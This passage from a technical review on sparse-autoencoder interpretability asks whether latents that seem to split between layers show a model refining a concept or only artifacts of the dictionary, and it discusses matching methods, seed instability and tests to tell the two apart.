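Laptev and colleagues (2025) trace latents backwards through Gemma 2 2B. For each latent in the residual stream after a layer, they find the nearest latent by decoder cosine in the previous residual stream, the attention output and the MLP output. The cosines suggest where the latent came from:

| Cosine with the previous residual stream | Cosine with the attention or MLP output | Classification |
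|---|---|---|
| High | Low | Translated: carried over from the previous layer |
| High | High | Processed: already present, but changed by attention or the MLP |
| Low | High | Newborn: created by attention or the MLP |
| Low | Low | Not explained by the nearest match |

Repeating this at every layer produces a flow graph, which traces a latent back through earlier layers. In one graph, for particle physics, a latent at layer 7 has a cosine of 0.82 with an MLP latent and 0.30 with its nearest predecessor in the residual stream. For a latent at layer 17, the corresponding cosines are 0.79 and 0.48. Laptev and colleagues describe both latents as processed, but in their steering experiments they cut a graph wherever the cosine with the previous residual stream falls below 0.5. Both latents would be newborn by that standard, so whether a concept appears to have changed or to have just emerged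 can depend on the threshold.

The classification offers some evidence about the cause of a split. If an MLP has added $c_i$ to an existing $p$, a child along $p + c_i$ has a cosine of 0.71 with both the old parent and an MLP latent for $c_i$, so it would probably count as processed. If $c_i$ was already present and only the later dictionary separates it, the child need not resemble the MLP's output and might count as translated. This evidence is indirect because an MLP can also strengthen a distinction already easy to read.

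Two later latents can share a nearest predecessor even if that predecessor has not split, because every later latent has a nearest predecessor, however distant. If each latent in one dictionary were assigned a random predecessor from another dictionary of the same size, about 26% of the earlier latents would have two or more successors, and 37% would have none. To count splits, researchers would need to set a minimum similarity and show that latents share predecessors more often than chance predicts.

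To check their matches against activations, Laptev and colleagues took 5,000 tokens from general web text, children's stories, mathematical text and Python code. For every active latent, they recorded which of its three nearest predecessors were also active. In the largest group, "from nowhere", none of the three were active. They suggest sporadic firing or matching errors as explanations. Matching errors are plausible, since Droste and colleagues found that many causally linked latents have low decoder cosine similarity. The same latent could belong to different groups on different tokens, so the group sizes measure how often each pattern occurs, not the number of newborn latents.

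The balance between the groups changed rapidly up to about layer 5. After layer 18, fewer latents had their only active predecessor in the MLP output, and more came from the residual stream alone. Laptev and colleagues take this to mean that later layers form fewer new features. Their finding contrasts with the high turnover in late GPT-2 layers, but the two studies use different models and matching rules.

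Uneven sparsity across layers could contribute to the early changes, but it is unlikely to be the only cause. Laptev and colleagues took their descriptions from the same website as *Mechanistic Permutability*, so they probably used the same SAEs, whose L0 also settles at layer 5. However, a similar pattern appeared in SAEs for a Llama model, where the first phase lasted until layer 8. These SAEs were originally TopK, which should have kept their L0 more even.

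The researchers also tested whether removing a latent's predecessors stopped it from firing. Removing the nearest predecessor worked much better than removing a random one of the nearest five, so decoder cosine carries some causal information. When a latent had active predecessors in both the residual stream and another component, they usually had to remove all of them to stop it from firing. They also found many more of these combinations, especially of the residual stream and the MLP, when they considered the five nearest candidates in each place. Keeping only the nearest predecessor would therefore miss some of the latents that combine in a merge.

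Splits caused by a dictionary can also clutter diagrams that follow a concept across layers. *Encoding and Propagation of Grammatical Number in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that some features are clearly shared between layers, but its authors suspect that their SAEs split what should have been single features, which greatly complicated their circuit diagrams. To remove the duplicates, they would need a way to tell whether an MLP's weights let it distinguish two latents with similar directions.

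### Allowing for several matches

Matching backwards, as Laptev and colleagues do, can show splits but not merges, while matching forwards can show merges but not splits. *Semantic Convergence* (2025) applies both one-to-one and many-to-one matching to layers of two different models. Its many-to-one rule links each latent in one model to the latent in the other that it correlates with most, even if another latent is already matched to it. Researchers could look for splits and merges within one model by applying this rule in both directions and setting a minimum correlation.

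Cao, Do and Thai (2026), in *Semantic Optimal Transport for Sparse Autoencoder Feature Matching and Circuit Compression*, argue that decoder directions are unreliable for matching latents across distant layers because each SAE learns to reconstruct different activations. To compare two latents, they instead collect the later layer's activations at the tokens on which each latent fires most strongly. The distance between the latents is the least movement needed to turn one weighted collection of activations into the other. They report that this method matches latents more accurately than decoder directions do, for both neighbouring and distant layers.

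This method can also match several later latents to the same earlier one, but it may miss some children. If nearly all of a parent's strongest tokens belong to one child, the others would look unrelated to the parent. Even if the parent's tokens were split evenly among four children, matching any one child to the parent would mean moving three quarters of that child's weight to tokens where it doesn't fire. Another narrow latent with similar contexts could then be closer to the child than its true parent is.

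Suvorikova and colleagues measure the division itself. Their method gives each latent a weight equal to its average squared activation, then finds the cheapest way to distribute the weights in one dictionary over the latents in another. The cost is low for latents that fire together. Write $P_{jk}$ for the weight that goes from latent $j$ to latent $k$, and $a_j$ for the total weight of latent $j$. The fraction

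$$T_{jk} = \frac{P_{jk}}{a_j}$$

then shows how much of latent $j$ each counterpart receives. In their idealized split, a parent with four equal children gives a quarter of its weight to each.

The method was developed for SAEs at the same location in a model. In principle it could also compare layers, because the costs depend only on when latents fire and how strongly. But the fractions equal the children's shares only when the calculation is limited to the parent and its children. In a full dictionary, every other latent competes for the same weight. Absorption also divides the weights. In the earlier example, where "short" absorbs a fifth of the cases of "starts with S", the parent would send 80% of its weight to the later parent and 20% to the "short" latent, even though the model had not changed.

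## The inference from an observed split to a refined concept

A researcher who finds a parent latent in one layer's dictionary and several children in the next may conclude that the model has refined the concept. Written out, the argument runs:

1. A parent latent in one layer's dictionary matches several narrower latents in the next layer's dictionary.
2. The two dictionaries are equally fine.
3. The matches are reliable.
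4. Therefore the model refined the concept between the two layers.

Anyone who reads a graph of matched latents as a record of what the model computes relies on an inference like this. The first premise is an observation that a researcher can check. The children should together cover most of the tokens on which the parent fires, and no other latent in the earlier dictionary should match them better than the parent does. If the earlier dictionary already had a latent for each child alongside the parent, the distinction isn't new. If the observation passes both checks, the conclusion then depends on the two dictionaries being equally fine-grained and the matching being reliable.

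### Are the dictionaries equally fine?

To conclude that the model refined a concept, we need to assume that both dictionaries would divide the concept into the same number of latents if the model represented it in the same way. Researchers can make two dictionaries equally fine in the sense of having the same width, L0 and training, although the L0 of published SAEs often differs between layers. But equal settings don't guarantee that the dictionaries would divide the concept equally, as a thought experiment shows.

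Take the earlier weekday example, but with $k = 4$ equally common variants and a difference between them that can be weak or strong. On the concept's tokens the activation is

$$x = p + a\,c_i$$

where $p$ and $c_i$ are the shared and specific directions as before, and $a$ is the strength of the difference between variants. A single latent along the average leaves a squared error of $a^2(1 - 1/k)$, while four latents, one per variant, leave none. Only one latent is active on each token in either case, so a penalty on the number of active latents doesn't affect the choice.

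In model A, the layer raises $a$ from 0.1 to 1, perhaps because attention brings in context. The gain from splitting rises from 0.0075 to 0.75 per token. In model B, the layer does nothing to these tokens, so $a$ stays at 0.5 and the gain at 0.19. However, some concepts that occur on other tokens fade in this layer, which frees the latents that represented them.

To see why model B also produces a split, suppose that $g$ latents share the four variants between them. The error is then $a^2(1 - g/k)$, so each extra latent saves $a^2/k$ on the concept's tokens. If these make up a fraction $f$ of the text, and the same latent would save $v$ on average if it represented something else, the concept gets the extra latent when

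$$\frac{f a^2}{k} > v$$

Every extra latent saves the same amount, so the best dictionary goes straight from one latent to four when this condition is met. With $f$ at 1% and plausible values for $v$, the two models compare as follows:

| | A, earlier layer | A, later layer | B, earlier layer | B, later layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strength of the difference, $a$ | 0.1 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Saving per extra latent, in thousandths | 0.025 | 2.5 | 0.625 | 0.625 |
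| Value of a latent elsewhere, $v$, in thousandths | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.4 |
| Latents for the concept | 1 | 4 | 1 | 4 |

Both models give the same match graph, although only model A has refined anything. In each graph, every child has a necessity of 1, a sufficiency of 0.25, and the parent as its nearest predecessor. A low decoder cosine between parent and child isn't a reliable sign of refinement either. The cosine is 0.72 in model A and 0.92 in model B, but it would be 0.73 in a version of model B with $a$ fixed at 1.3.

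Model B is plausible. Balcells and colleagues suggested that early layers of GPT-2 build up features that the model later drops. If so, a dictionary of constant width would have to reassign the latents that had represented them.

Someone who accepts the argument can reasonably reply that the value of a latent elsewhere is common to the whole dictionary, so if it falls, many concepts that were just short of splitting should split at the same layer. A fall in that value makes it hard to explain why one concept splits while others of similar frequency and strength stay whole. But to find concepts for this comparison, the researcher needs ones with similar values of $fa^2/k$ in the earlier layer, which requires measuring $a$ in the activations. Measuring $a$ in both layers would settle the matter without any latents.

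Much wider dictionaries wouldn't help either. They would make $v$ so small that the concept would split in both layers in both models, and the graph would show no split between the layers. Dorrell's result on very wide dictionaries also showed that there is no width at which a dictionary finishes dividing concepts.

Similar reconstruction quality is weak evidence that two dictionaries are equally fine. In *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026) varied only the amount of activation data used to train SAEs on one layer. For BatchTopK SAEs on Gemma 2 2B, training on 50 million tokens gave reconstructions very close to those from 500 million, but only 29% of the latents had a close match in the SAE trained on the full amount. At 5 million tokens, reconstruction was only modestly worse, but just 2% of the latents had a close match. Ghosh and colleagues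 didn't measure how finely each SAE divided a concept, but their results show that different sets of latents can reconstruct a layer about equally well.

### Disagreement between seeds

Matching is unreliable even between SAEs trained on the same layer. *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* counts a latent as shared between two SAEs if matching by encoder and matching by decoder both pair it with the same latent, with a cosine of at least 0.7 in each case. Two SAEs with about 32,000 latents, trained on the same MLP of Pythia-160M and differing only in random seed, shared 42% of their latents. For SAEs with 131,000 latents on Llama 3 8B, the figure was 30%. Among nine SAEs trained on the Pythia layer, about 35% of the latents in each had no counterpart in the other eight.

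Some of these unmatched latents were easy to interpret. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of United States Supreme Court cases, but its assigned partner in the other SAE responded to characters inside longer words. A child latent with a clear meaning therefore may not reappear if the same layer's SAE is retrained.

The same paper reports that Google DeepMind's interpretability team told the researchers every SAE in Gemma Scope started from the same random seed. It concludes that the successful matching between layers in *Mechanistic Permutability* probably depends on this. The shared seed may also have improved the matches in the flow graphs of Laptev and colleagues. Some latents in neighbouring dictionaries may resemble each other because they started from the same random weights, and such a match is weak evidence about the model.

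Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, trained 96 TopK SAEs with 16,384 latents each on layer 7 of GPT-2, changing only the initialization. They counted a latent as reappearing in another SAE if that SAE had a latent with a decoder cosine similarity of at least 0.7 to it. On average, a latent reappeared in about 75% of the other SAEs. About 52% of latents were stable, reappearing in at least 95% of the other SAEs, and about 10% were unstable, reappearing in at most 5%. So between two of these SAEs, roughly a quarter of the latents would seem to vanish and another quarter to appear, even though both SAEs were trained on the same layer and no model computation separates them.

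More training reduces the unstable share, but it levelled off at about 8% after 10 billion tokens. SAEs trained with an L1 penalty had almost no unstable latents, but at a similar L0 they explained 83% of the variance instead of 89%. The unstable share also fell with depth in GPT-2. A seed baseline measured for one type of SAE at one layer therefore can't be assumed to apply to another type or layer.

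*Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* points to the many local optima of the training loss to explain why the seeds disagree. Dorrell's analysis suggests these are hard to avoid. An idealized dictionary is guaranteed to have no inferior local optima once its width reaches $N(N+1)/2$ for $N$ activations, which is about $5 \times 10^{17}$ latents for the billion activations on which Gerasimov and colleagues trained each SAE.

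Gerasimov and colleagues offer a geometric explanation for why some latents are unstable across training runs. The directions of unstable latents occupy fewer effective dimensions than those of stable ones, and the subspace they span in one SAE closely fits the unstable latents of the others. SAEs from different runs may therefore represent the same region of activation space with different directions. To test whether this could happen, they built artificial data in 32 dimensions, with 80 features in general directions and 20 confined to a single plane. SAEs recovered the 80 almost every time, while latents for the plane reappeared only about 25% of the time. They don't claim that every unstable latent in a language model arises this way.

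A plane also shows how a change of random seed can look like splitting. Suppose one SAE covers a plane with six directions, at 0°, 60°, 120° and so on, while another SAE, trained with a different seed, uses 30°, 90°, 150° and so on. Each latent is then 30° from two latents in the other SAE, a cosine of 0.87, and at least 90° from the rest. Every latent therefore seems both to have split in two and to be a merger of two.

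Something similar appeared when Suvorikova and colleagues used their transport method to compare SAEs trained from different seeds. Each SAE had 64 latents and was trained on a tiny language model for children's stories. Two latents, one in each SAE, had "mom", "dad" and "my" among their top tokens. On stories about families, the first sent 98.75% of its weight to the second but supplied only 54.76% of the second's weight. Both SAEs read the same activations, but if they had read different layers, this would look like a narrow latent merging into a broader one, or like part of a split if the order were reversed.

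Child latents are more exposed to this noise than parent latents because a clean split replaces one latent with several that each fire less often and carry less of the total activation. In the GPT-2 experiment, unstable latents fired on 0.18% of tokens on average and stable ones on 0.44%. Suvorikova and colleagues found a similar imbalance across three larger models. The group of latents with 10% of the energy (summed squared activation) accounted for 28% to 40% of the difference between seeds, while the group with 50% of the energy accounted for 16% to 29%.

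### The case for trusting the matches

Counting only splits whose parent and children recur in nearly every seed may still include splits caused by the dictionary. In model B, the freed latents would go to the same concept in every run, so the four children would be as stable as those in model A. Gerasimov and colleagues do give some grounds for counting this way. In GPT-2, they found that most matches with the next layer involve stable latents. When they trained SAEs on a GPT-2 with random weights, the share of stable latents collapsed, so stability seems to depend on something the model learned.

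A stronger defence is that changing the seed rarely produces a clean split, though it produces many poor matches. The best evidence comes from vision models. Li (2026), in *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds*, removed one latent's contribution at a layer, then separately removed the contribution of its match from another seed's SAE. A pair passed if the two resulting changes in the model's output differed by at most half the size of the first change. Between 12% and 70% of pairs passed, depending on the model, the layer and the SAE's width.

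Li then allowed for splits by replacing the single match with a weighted combination of all the latents in the other SAE. If one latent had simply become four, the combination should have reproduced its effect. In each setting, only 41 to 62 more of the 2,560 pairs passed, about 2%. Among pairs that were poorly matched initially, at most 11 passed. Most of the disagreement between seeds must therefore take some other form, such as overlapping pieces of several latents.

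If language models behave in the same way, a clean split of a parent into children between layers is unlikely to be due to the random seed alone. This supports the argument, but Li's SAEs used an L1 penalty, which tends to make latents more stable, so TopK SAEs might produce more clean splits between seeds. Testing this requires counting those splits in a language model with the same rule used between layers, which nobody seems to have done.

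### Splits that a threshold hides

Unreliable matching can also conceal a split. The square-root rule of Suvorikova and colleagues shows how. If a child copies its parent's activation $z$ on a subset $A$ of inputs that holds a share $s$ of the parent's energy, their activation similarity is

$$\frac{\mathbb{E}[z \cdot z\mathbf{1}_A]}{\sqrt{\mathbb{E}[z^2]\;\mathbb{E}[z^2\mathbf{1}_A]}} = \frac{s\,\mathbb{E}[z^2]}{\sqrt{s}\;\mathbb{E}[z^2]} = \sqrt{s}$$

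where $\mathbf{1}_A$ is 1 on the child's inputs and 0 elsewhere. Two children with 91% and 9% of the energy therefore have similarities of 0.95 and 0.30. What a researcher reports depends on where the threshold lies:

| Shares of the two children | Similarities | Threshold of 0.95 | Threshold of 0.7 | Threshold of 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 91% and 9% | 0.95 and 0.30 | One survivor, one newcomer | One survivor, one newcomer | Split |
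| 50% and 50% | 0.71 and 0.71 | One vanished, two newcomers | Split | Split |

Of these thresholds, only 0.3 detects both splits, but it would also include many latents only loosely connected to the parent. The smaller child has only 9% of the energy, but energy depends on how strongly the parent fires as well as how often. This child could therefore cover a third of the parent's tokens if the parent fired on them at about 45% of its strength elsewhere.

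Suvorikova and colleagues compare dictionaries at one location in a model, where a child can copy its parent's activation exactly. Between layers, activation strength may also change. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, no latent that fires only within $A$ can have a similarity above $\sqrt{s}$, whatever its strength on each token. A threshold between layers therefore misses at least as many splits as one within a layer.

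Decoder cosine can't reliably fill the gap, because it can vary independently of activation similarity. Suvorikova and colleagues prove this with two constructions, which also show how each measure can suggest a misleading split. In the first, a single direction varies in strength, and one latent fires when the strength is at most 2 while another fires when it is above 2. Decoder cosine would match both perfectly to an earlier latent in that direction, so they would look like its children, though they only separate weak cases from strong ones. In the second, two latents have perpendicular directions but always fire together. An earlier latent along their sum would have an activation similarity of 1 with both, so the graph would show two children, neither of them narrower than the parent.

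Li's measure of the difference between two latents' contributions at the layer combines both similarities:

$$1 + r^2 - 2rc\rho$$

Here $c$ is the decoder cosine, $\rho$ is the activation similarity and $r$ is the size of the second latent's activations relative to the first's. A child that keeps its parent's direction has $c = 1$ and $r = \rho = \sqrt{s}$, so the difference is $1 - s$. In an even split into two, each child has a difference of 0.5, which exceeds Li's limit of 0.25. Judging the children one at a time would therefore miss the split, even though together they reproduce the parent exactly. Comparing directions alone can cause the opposite error, a false match. In one vision model, 208 of the 512 pairs whose encoder and decoder cosines both exceeded 0.7 failed the output test.

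Optimal transport needs no threshold, so the smaller child in the uneven split would stay visible, with 9% of the parent's weight. However, the fractions depend on the text as well as the dictionaries. When Suvorikova and colleagues compared stories about animals with stories about families using the same SAEs, they could reject the hypothesis of equal fractions in 91 of 120 tests. A split that looks even on one collection of text may therefore look like one surviving feature and one new one on another.

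Cao and colleagues compare layers with optimal transport, but they test matches one pair of latents at a time. For each pair of layers, they sampled 100 pairs of latents and asked a language model whether the latents in each pair were similar. Accuracy could be good on the whole sample but poor on child latents, which may be a small part of it.

### How much a single split should count

Since equal fineness and reliable matching both hold only roughly, it is better to treat a split as evidence with a certain error rate than as proof. Let $\pi$ be the fraction of concepts that the model refines at a given layer, $d$ the chance that a refined concept shows up as a split, and $b$ the chance that an unrefined one does. Then

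$$P(\text{refined} \mid \text{split}) = \frac{\pi d}{\pi d + (1 - \pi)\,b}$$

Suppose, for illustration, that $\pi$ is 5% and $d$ is 60%. If $b$ is also 5%, observing a split raises the probability of refinement from 5% to 39%. The probability is 61% if $b$ is 2%, and 76% if $b$ is 1%. Comparing seeds on one layer can measure only the part of $b$ that comes from retraining. It misses cases like model B, where the two layers differ, but not in the concept that has split.

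## Tests that separate a change in the model from a change in the dictionary

Models A and B produce the same graph of matched latents, so a researcher needs other evidence to tell them apart. This evidence can come from the activations on either side of the layer, from the layer's updates, or from dictionaries trained differently.

An invented example, based on the "evidence" latents that Balcells and colleagues found, illustrates the tests. The earlier layer's dictionary has one latent for the word "evidence", and the later layer's has a child latent for evidence in court, which fires on 270 of 300 courtroom uses of the word.

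### One dictionary on both sides of the layer

The easiest test needs no new SAE. The researcher runs the later layer's encoder on the residual stream before and after that layer, and counts how often the child feature fires on the same 300 tokens in each case. Both counts use the same dictionary, so any difference between them comes from the activations.

If the child fires on 260 of the tokens when it is run on activations from before the layer, the distinction was already there and the earlier dictionary had no latent for it. If it fires on only 30, the layer probably added the distinction, unless a general shift in the activations could explain the drop.

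Such shifts are common. *Residual Stream Analysis with Multi-Layer SAEs* (Lawson, Farnik and colleagues, 2024) found that the average length of the residual-stream vector grows with depth. An encoder's thresholds suit only the layer it was trained on. Suppose the child fires when its linear reading of the stream exceeds 1, and the reading on courtroom uses is 1.2 after the layer. If the earlier stream has the same composition but is 20% shorter, the reading there is 0.96 and the child fires on none of the 300 tokens. A layer can also push the reading above the threshold by adding the same vector to every token, whether or not the token is a courtroom use.

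The obvious correction, giving both layers the same mean and total variance, can go wrong when one direction dominates the variance. In *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, Delisle and Tan (2026) studied the very large values that language models produce in a few dimensions at a few tokens. In the middle layers of ten models, these values put 70% to 99.9% of the variance along a single direction, the first principal component. In Pythia-1.4B, the share was 93–94% at layers 3 and 12 but only 11% at the final layer. Equalizing the total variance of layer 12 and the final layer would make everything outside that direction more than three times smaller at layer 12 than at the final layer. This could stop a child feature from activating at layer 12 even if it represents the same thing in both layers. Leaving the dominant direction out when measuring scale is safer. The share usually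 differs much less between neighbouring layers, except where the model creates or removes the large values.

A more flexible correction comes from *ReSAE* (2026), which fits an affine map from one chosen layer to the next,

$$h^{(\ell_{m+1})} \approx A_m h^{(\ell_m)} + c_m$$

and trains the later SAE only on what the map fails to predict. A researcher could instead apply the later dictionary to the map's prediction, which would also correct for rotated directions. But the map might learn to lengthen the direction that separates courtroom uses from others, so that a distinction the layer had amplified would seem to have been at full strength all along. Context from other tokens is safe from this problem, because no map of the vector at "evidence" can supply information that the vector lacks.

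Control latents show whether a correction has worked. A latent that fires on "evidence" in every context should fire about equally often before and after the layer. If it does, the child's drop from 270 to 30 is informative. If the control also stops firing, the dictionary doesn't fit the earlier layer. In a TopK SAE, the child can also disappear because other latents push it out of the top $K$, so the researcher should record its activation before that selection.

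Droste and colleagues use a narrower version of this test, with both inputs taken from the same layer. They encode the stream after layer $i$, and again with the MLP's output subtracted:

$$\Delta z = E\big(r^{(i)}\big) - E\big(r^{(i)} - m^{(i)}\big)$$

Here $E$ is the encoder of that layer's residual-stream SAE. Both inputs include the attention output, so a nonzero difference for a latent must come from the MLP. Subtracting the MLP's output also removes its average over all tokens, which again shifts the mean. Replacing the output with that average would avoid the shift.

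Running the earlier layer's dictionary on the later layer's residual stream tests whether the parent's direction is still present. If the general "evidence" latent still fires on courtroom uses, the model has kept that direction, even if the later dictionary has no latent for it.

### Wider dictionaries at the earlier layer

A researcher can also train wider SAEs on the earlier layer and look for the courtroom child among their latents. For a split between layers 12 and 13 of Gemma 2 2B, the researcher could use Gemma Scope's layer 12 SAEs, which come in several widths. If the child appears when the dictionary doubles in size, the later layer didn't create the distinction.

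A child that fails to appear is harder to interpret. In the earlier thought experiment, a concept gets another latent when $fa^2/k$ exceeds $v$, the value of using that latent elsewhere. For the concept to split at the earlier layer, $v$ has to fall by a little over a third in model B and fortyfold in model A. A very wide dictionary might lower $v$ that far in model A, and the children would then appear before the layer, even though the layer makes the difference between them ten times stronger.

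The width at which a child first appears is therefore more useful than whether it appears at all. It needs a comparison with the later layer and with other concepts, as in these invented results:

| | First width at the earlier layer | First width at the later layer |
|---|---|---|
| Courtroom uses of "evidence" | 262,144 | 16,384 |
| Typical concept of similar frequency | 32,768 | 16,384 |

The typical concept needs a dictionary twice as wide at the earlier layer as at the later one, which suggests that dictionaries at the earlier layer are generally coarser. The courtroom child feature needs one 16 times as wide. The remaining factor of eight is specific to this concept and is evidence that the layer strengthened it.

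Wide dictionaries can produce false matches, because one of 262,144 latents may resemble the child by chance. Choosing the best match on half of the text and measuring it on the other half guards against this. Wide dictionaries can also hide a child, because absorption gets worse with width and the courtroom uses may be split among latents for particular courts or phrases. A Matryoshka SAE would reduce this problem.

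A child latent can also be missing because of retraining noise. In the GPT-2 seed baseline, the average latent had about a 75% chance of reappearing in another SAE. Such a latent would be missing from all of three independent SAEs only 1.6% of the time, so training several SAEs at each width makes an absence much more convincing.

The child in the wide dictionary might just combine a direction for "evidence" with one for legal text. Even then, it counts against refinement, because the vector at "evidence" must already have encoded that the text was legal.

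### Probing both layers

Linear probes directly test whether a change meets the definition of refinement. The researcher collects 300 courtroom uses of "evidence" and 300 other uses, then trains one linear classifier on the residual stream before the layer and another on the stream after it. These classifiers take the whole vector as input, unlike the k-sparse probes used to study absorption, so their results don't depend on the dictionary.

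| Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Usable information, in bits | Reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| 94% | 95% | 0.67 to 0.71 | The distinction was already readable |
| 80% | 95% | 0.28 to 0.71 | This layer strengthened a partly readable distinction |
| 60% | 95% | 0.03 to 0.71 | This layer made most of the distinction readable |

The figures in bits assume, as before, that each classifier is as confident as it is accurate.

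The labels have to come from the text rather than from whether the child latent fires, because labels based on the latent would favor the later layer. The latent's activation is a thresholded linear function of the later layer's residual stream, so a classifier trained there can nearly copy the latent's encoder. A classifier at the earlier layer would also have to predict the latent's errors, including the 30 courtroom uses it misses. The accuracies could therefore differ even if the model's representation of the distinction had not changed between the layers.

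A linear classifier can also overfit. The residual stream in Gemma 2 2B has 2,304 dimensions, so the classifier can usually fit any labels on 600 training examples, even random ones. Accuracy therefore has to be measured on new text, preferably from different documents, because one trial transcript may repeat the same names and phrases. Even with 600 new examples, the standard error at 95% accuracy is about one percentage point, which is too large to distinguish 94% from 95%.

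Probes are also poor at detecting amplification. Suppose two variants have directions $a\,c_1$ and $a\,c_2$, and Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.05 blurs the line between them. The best classifier is then right with probability

$$\Phi\!\left(\frac{a}{\sqrt{2}\times 0.05}\right)$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. Raising $a$ from 0.1 to 1, as in model A, increases the accuracy only from 92% to nearly 100%. To detect the tenfold change, the researcher has to measure the distance between the two groups' average vectors and compare it with the size of the rest of the stream.

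A variant of the test that needs no labels uses linear regression to predict the child's reading, before any threshold, from the earlier stream. If $R^2$ is high among tokens where the parent fires, the child adds little that was not already linearly available. In *Sparse-to-Sparse Feature Learning for Cross-Layer Analysis and Steering*, Kaneko, Niwa and Baldwin (2026) found that, across eight language models, the readings of ordinary TopK SAEs at one layer predicted only 31% to 35% of the variance in the next layer's readings. A low $R^2$ for one child is therefore notable only if it is well below that of other latents in the same dictionary.

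### Removing or replacing an update

To find out which part of the layer is responsible, the researcher alters its attention or MLP output and encodes the resulting stream with the later SAE. In invented results for "evidence":

| Stream at "evidence" | Child fires on courtroom uses (of 300) | Child fires on other uses (of 300) |
|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 270 | 9 |
| MLP output replaced by its average | 255 | 10 |
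| Attention output replaced by its average, MLP run again | 40 | 8 |
| Attention output taken from a courtroom sentence, MLP run again | 268 | 190 |

Without attention's normal output, the child feature fails to fire on most courtroom uses of "evidence", and attention output from a courtroom sentence makes it fire on "evidence" in other texts. These results show that attention brings in the courtroom context. The MLP has to be rerun after attention's output is changed, because the MLP's input includes that output, and the MLP's old output could still contain the courtroom information.

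Subtracting both the attention and MLP outputs would restore the stream from before the layer and repeat the one-dictionary test. Changing them one at a time adds information. Sometimes neither change has much effect, even though the child feature was inactive before the layer. In that case, the MLP can compute the distinction from the earlier vector, and attention also supplies it.

The counts for other uses show whether an intervention only made the child weaker or stronger everywhere. Training a probe on the altered stream can show whether the two uses are still separable.

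Droste and colleagues carried out the largest experiment of this kind, although they removed the contributions of individual MLP latents instead of the whole output. They rank their candidate triples, each made up of an earlier latent $s$, an MLP latent $u$ and a later latent $t$, by

$$\frac{\mathbb{E}[z_t \mid s, u] - \mathbb{E}[z_t \mid s] - \mathbb{E}[z_t \mid u] + \mathbb{E}[z_t]}{\operatorname{std}(z_t)}$$

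where $z_t$ is the activation of $t$. The score is high when $t$ responds much more to the combination than to $s$ or $u$ separately. If $s$ were the general "evidence" latent and $u$ an MLP latent for legal context, a courtroom child that fires only when both are active would score highly.

Of the 262,735 triples tested in Pythia-160M, 38,125 showed a strong effect. Both decoder cosines were below 0.7 in 88.0% of these and below 0.4 in 62.1%. In a smaller experiment, removing the earlier latent instead had a strong effect on the MLP latent in 91.9% of the 4,096 highest-ranked pairs, so what the MLP writes often depends on which latents are already active.

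The result is weaker for Gemma-3-4B, where the share with both cosines below 0.7 was 53.6%. Choosing 30,000 triples by the cosine between $u$ and $t$ alone would have found 68.2% of the 12,139 strong ones. The researchers tested only the highest-ranked candidates, so we can't tell from this experiment how many strong triples the cosine would miss overall.

The threshold for a "strong" effect is also low, at two standard deviations of the later latent's activation. The Pythia SAEs keep 100 of 33,024 latents per token, so the average latent fires on 0.3% of tokens. If it always fires at the same strength, and the standard deviation is computed over all tokens, two standard deviations are only 11% of that strength. The standard deviation probably is computed that way, because the median effect in the smaller experiment was about 41 standard deviations, which would be hard to reach otherwise.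 Many strong triples could therefore involve a later latent that would keep firing without the MLP latent. The criterion ignores the sign of the change, so it also includes cases where the MLP latent was suppressing the later one.

Each of Droste and colleagues' triples has one later latent, and they did not study splitting, where several later latents divide the cases of one earlier latent. Their method could be extended by collecting all the triples that share an earlier latent, then checking whether a different MLP latent selects each later latent. This would be good evidence of refinement by the MLP, provided the later latents stop separating the cases when those MLP latents are removed.

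Removing a single latent's contribution has a further problem, which Delisle and Tan found in residual-stream SAEs. TopK SAEs often rebuild the dominant direction from several latents that each point only partly along it. Their other components cancel out, but not if one of the latents is removed. In the four models where they checked (GPT-2, Pythia-160M, Pythia-1.4B and Qwen-2.5-7B), removing only a latent's component outside the dominant direction reproduced 88% to 100% of the average damage that removing the whole latent did to the model's predictions. If SAEs on MLP outputs behave similarly, a child latent could react to the removal of an unrelated MLP latent. Replacing the whole MLP output avoids the problem because it doesn't rely on a dictionary to divide that output.

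### One dictionary for several layers

The remaining approach is to train the dictionaries for several layers together, which avoids matching latents afterwards. Four methods do this in different ways:

| Method | What connects the layers | What a new distinction should look like | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multi-layer SAE | One encoder and one decoder | The child fires after the layer but not before it | On a given token, most latents fire at only one layer |
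| Crosscoder | One set of activations, with a decoder for each layer | The child's decoder direction has almost no length before the layer | The sparsity penalty can erase a weak direction |
| RouteSAE | One SAE, which receives one layer's vector per input | No direct sign | It doesn't encode the same token before and after a layer |
| Sparse-to-sparse training | Each layer's latents learn to predict the next layer's | One earlier latent has strong links to several later ones | Training itself strengthens the links |

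Lawson and colleagues trained multi-layer SAEs on residual-stream vectors from every layer of a model, treating each vector as a separate example. They expected latents to switch on at some layer and stay on, since the stream preserves information. Over 10 million tokens, most latents fired at several layers, but on any one token a latent tended to fire at a single layer, which varied from token to token. A latent's variance over layers on one token was only about 1% to 10% of its variance over all tokens.

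Many latents fire after a layer but not before it, so a child latent that does this is weak evidence of refinement unless it is compared with other latents. Lawson and colleagues used learned linear maps to translate each layer's activations towards the final layer's directions, but their findings remained broadly the same. The SAEs' limit of 32 active latents per vector may contribute to this pattern, since a small change in the residual stream can push a latent out of the top 32.

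Crosscoders avoid the switching because a latent has one activation for all the layers. Only its decoder directions differ between them. A common form of the loss is

$$\mathcal{L} = \sum_{\ell} \Big\lVert x^{(\ell)} - \sum_j f_j\, d_j^{(\ell)} \Big\rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_j f_j \sum_{\ell} \lVert d_j^{(\ell)} \rVert$$

where $f_j$ is the shared activation of latent $j$ and $d_j^{(\ell)}$ is its decoder direction at layer $\ell$. If a distinction has strength $a_\ell$ at each layer and no other latent covers it, the best latent supplies only $\max(0,\, a_\ell - \lambda/2)$. With $\lambda = 0.4$ and strengths of 0.15 before the layer and 1 after it, the latent supplies 0 and 0.8. An amplified distinction would look entirely new.

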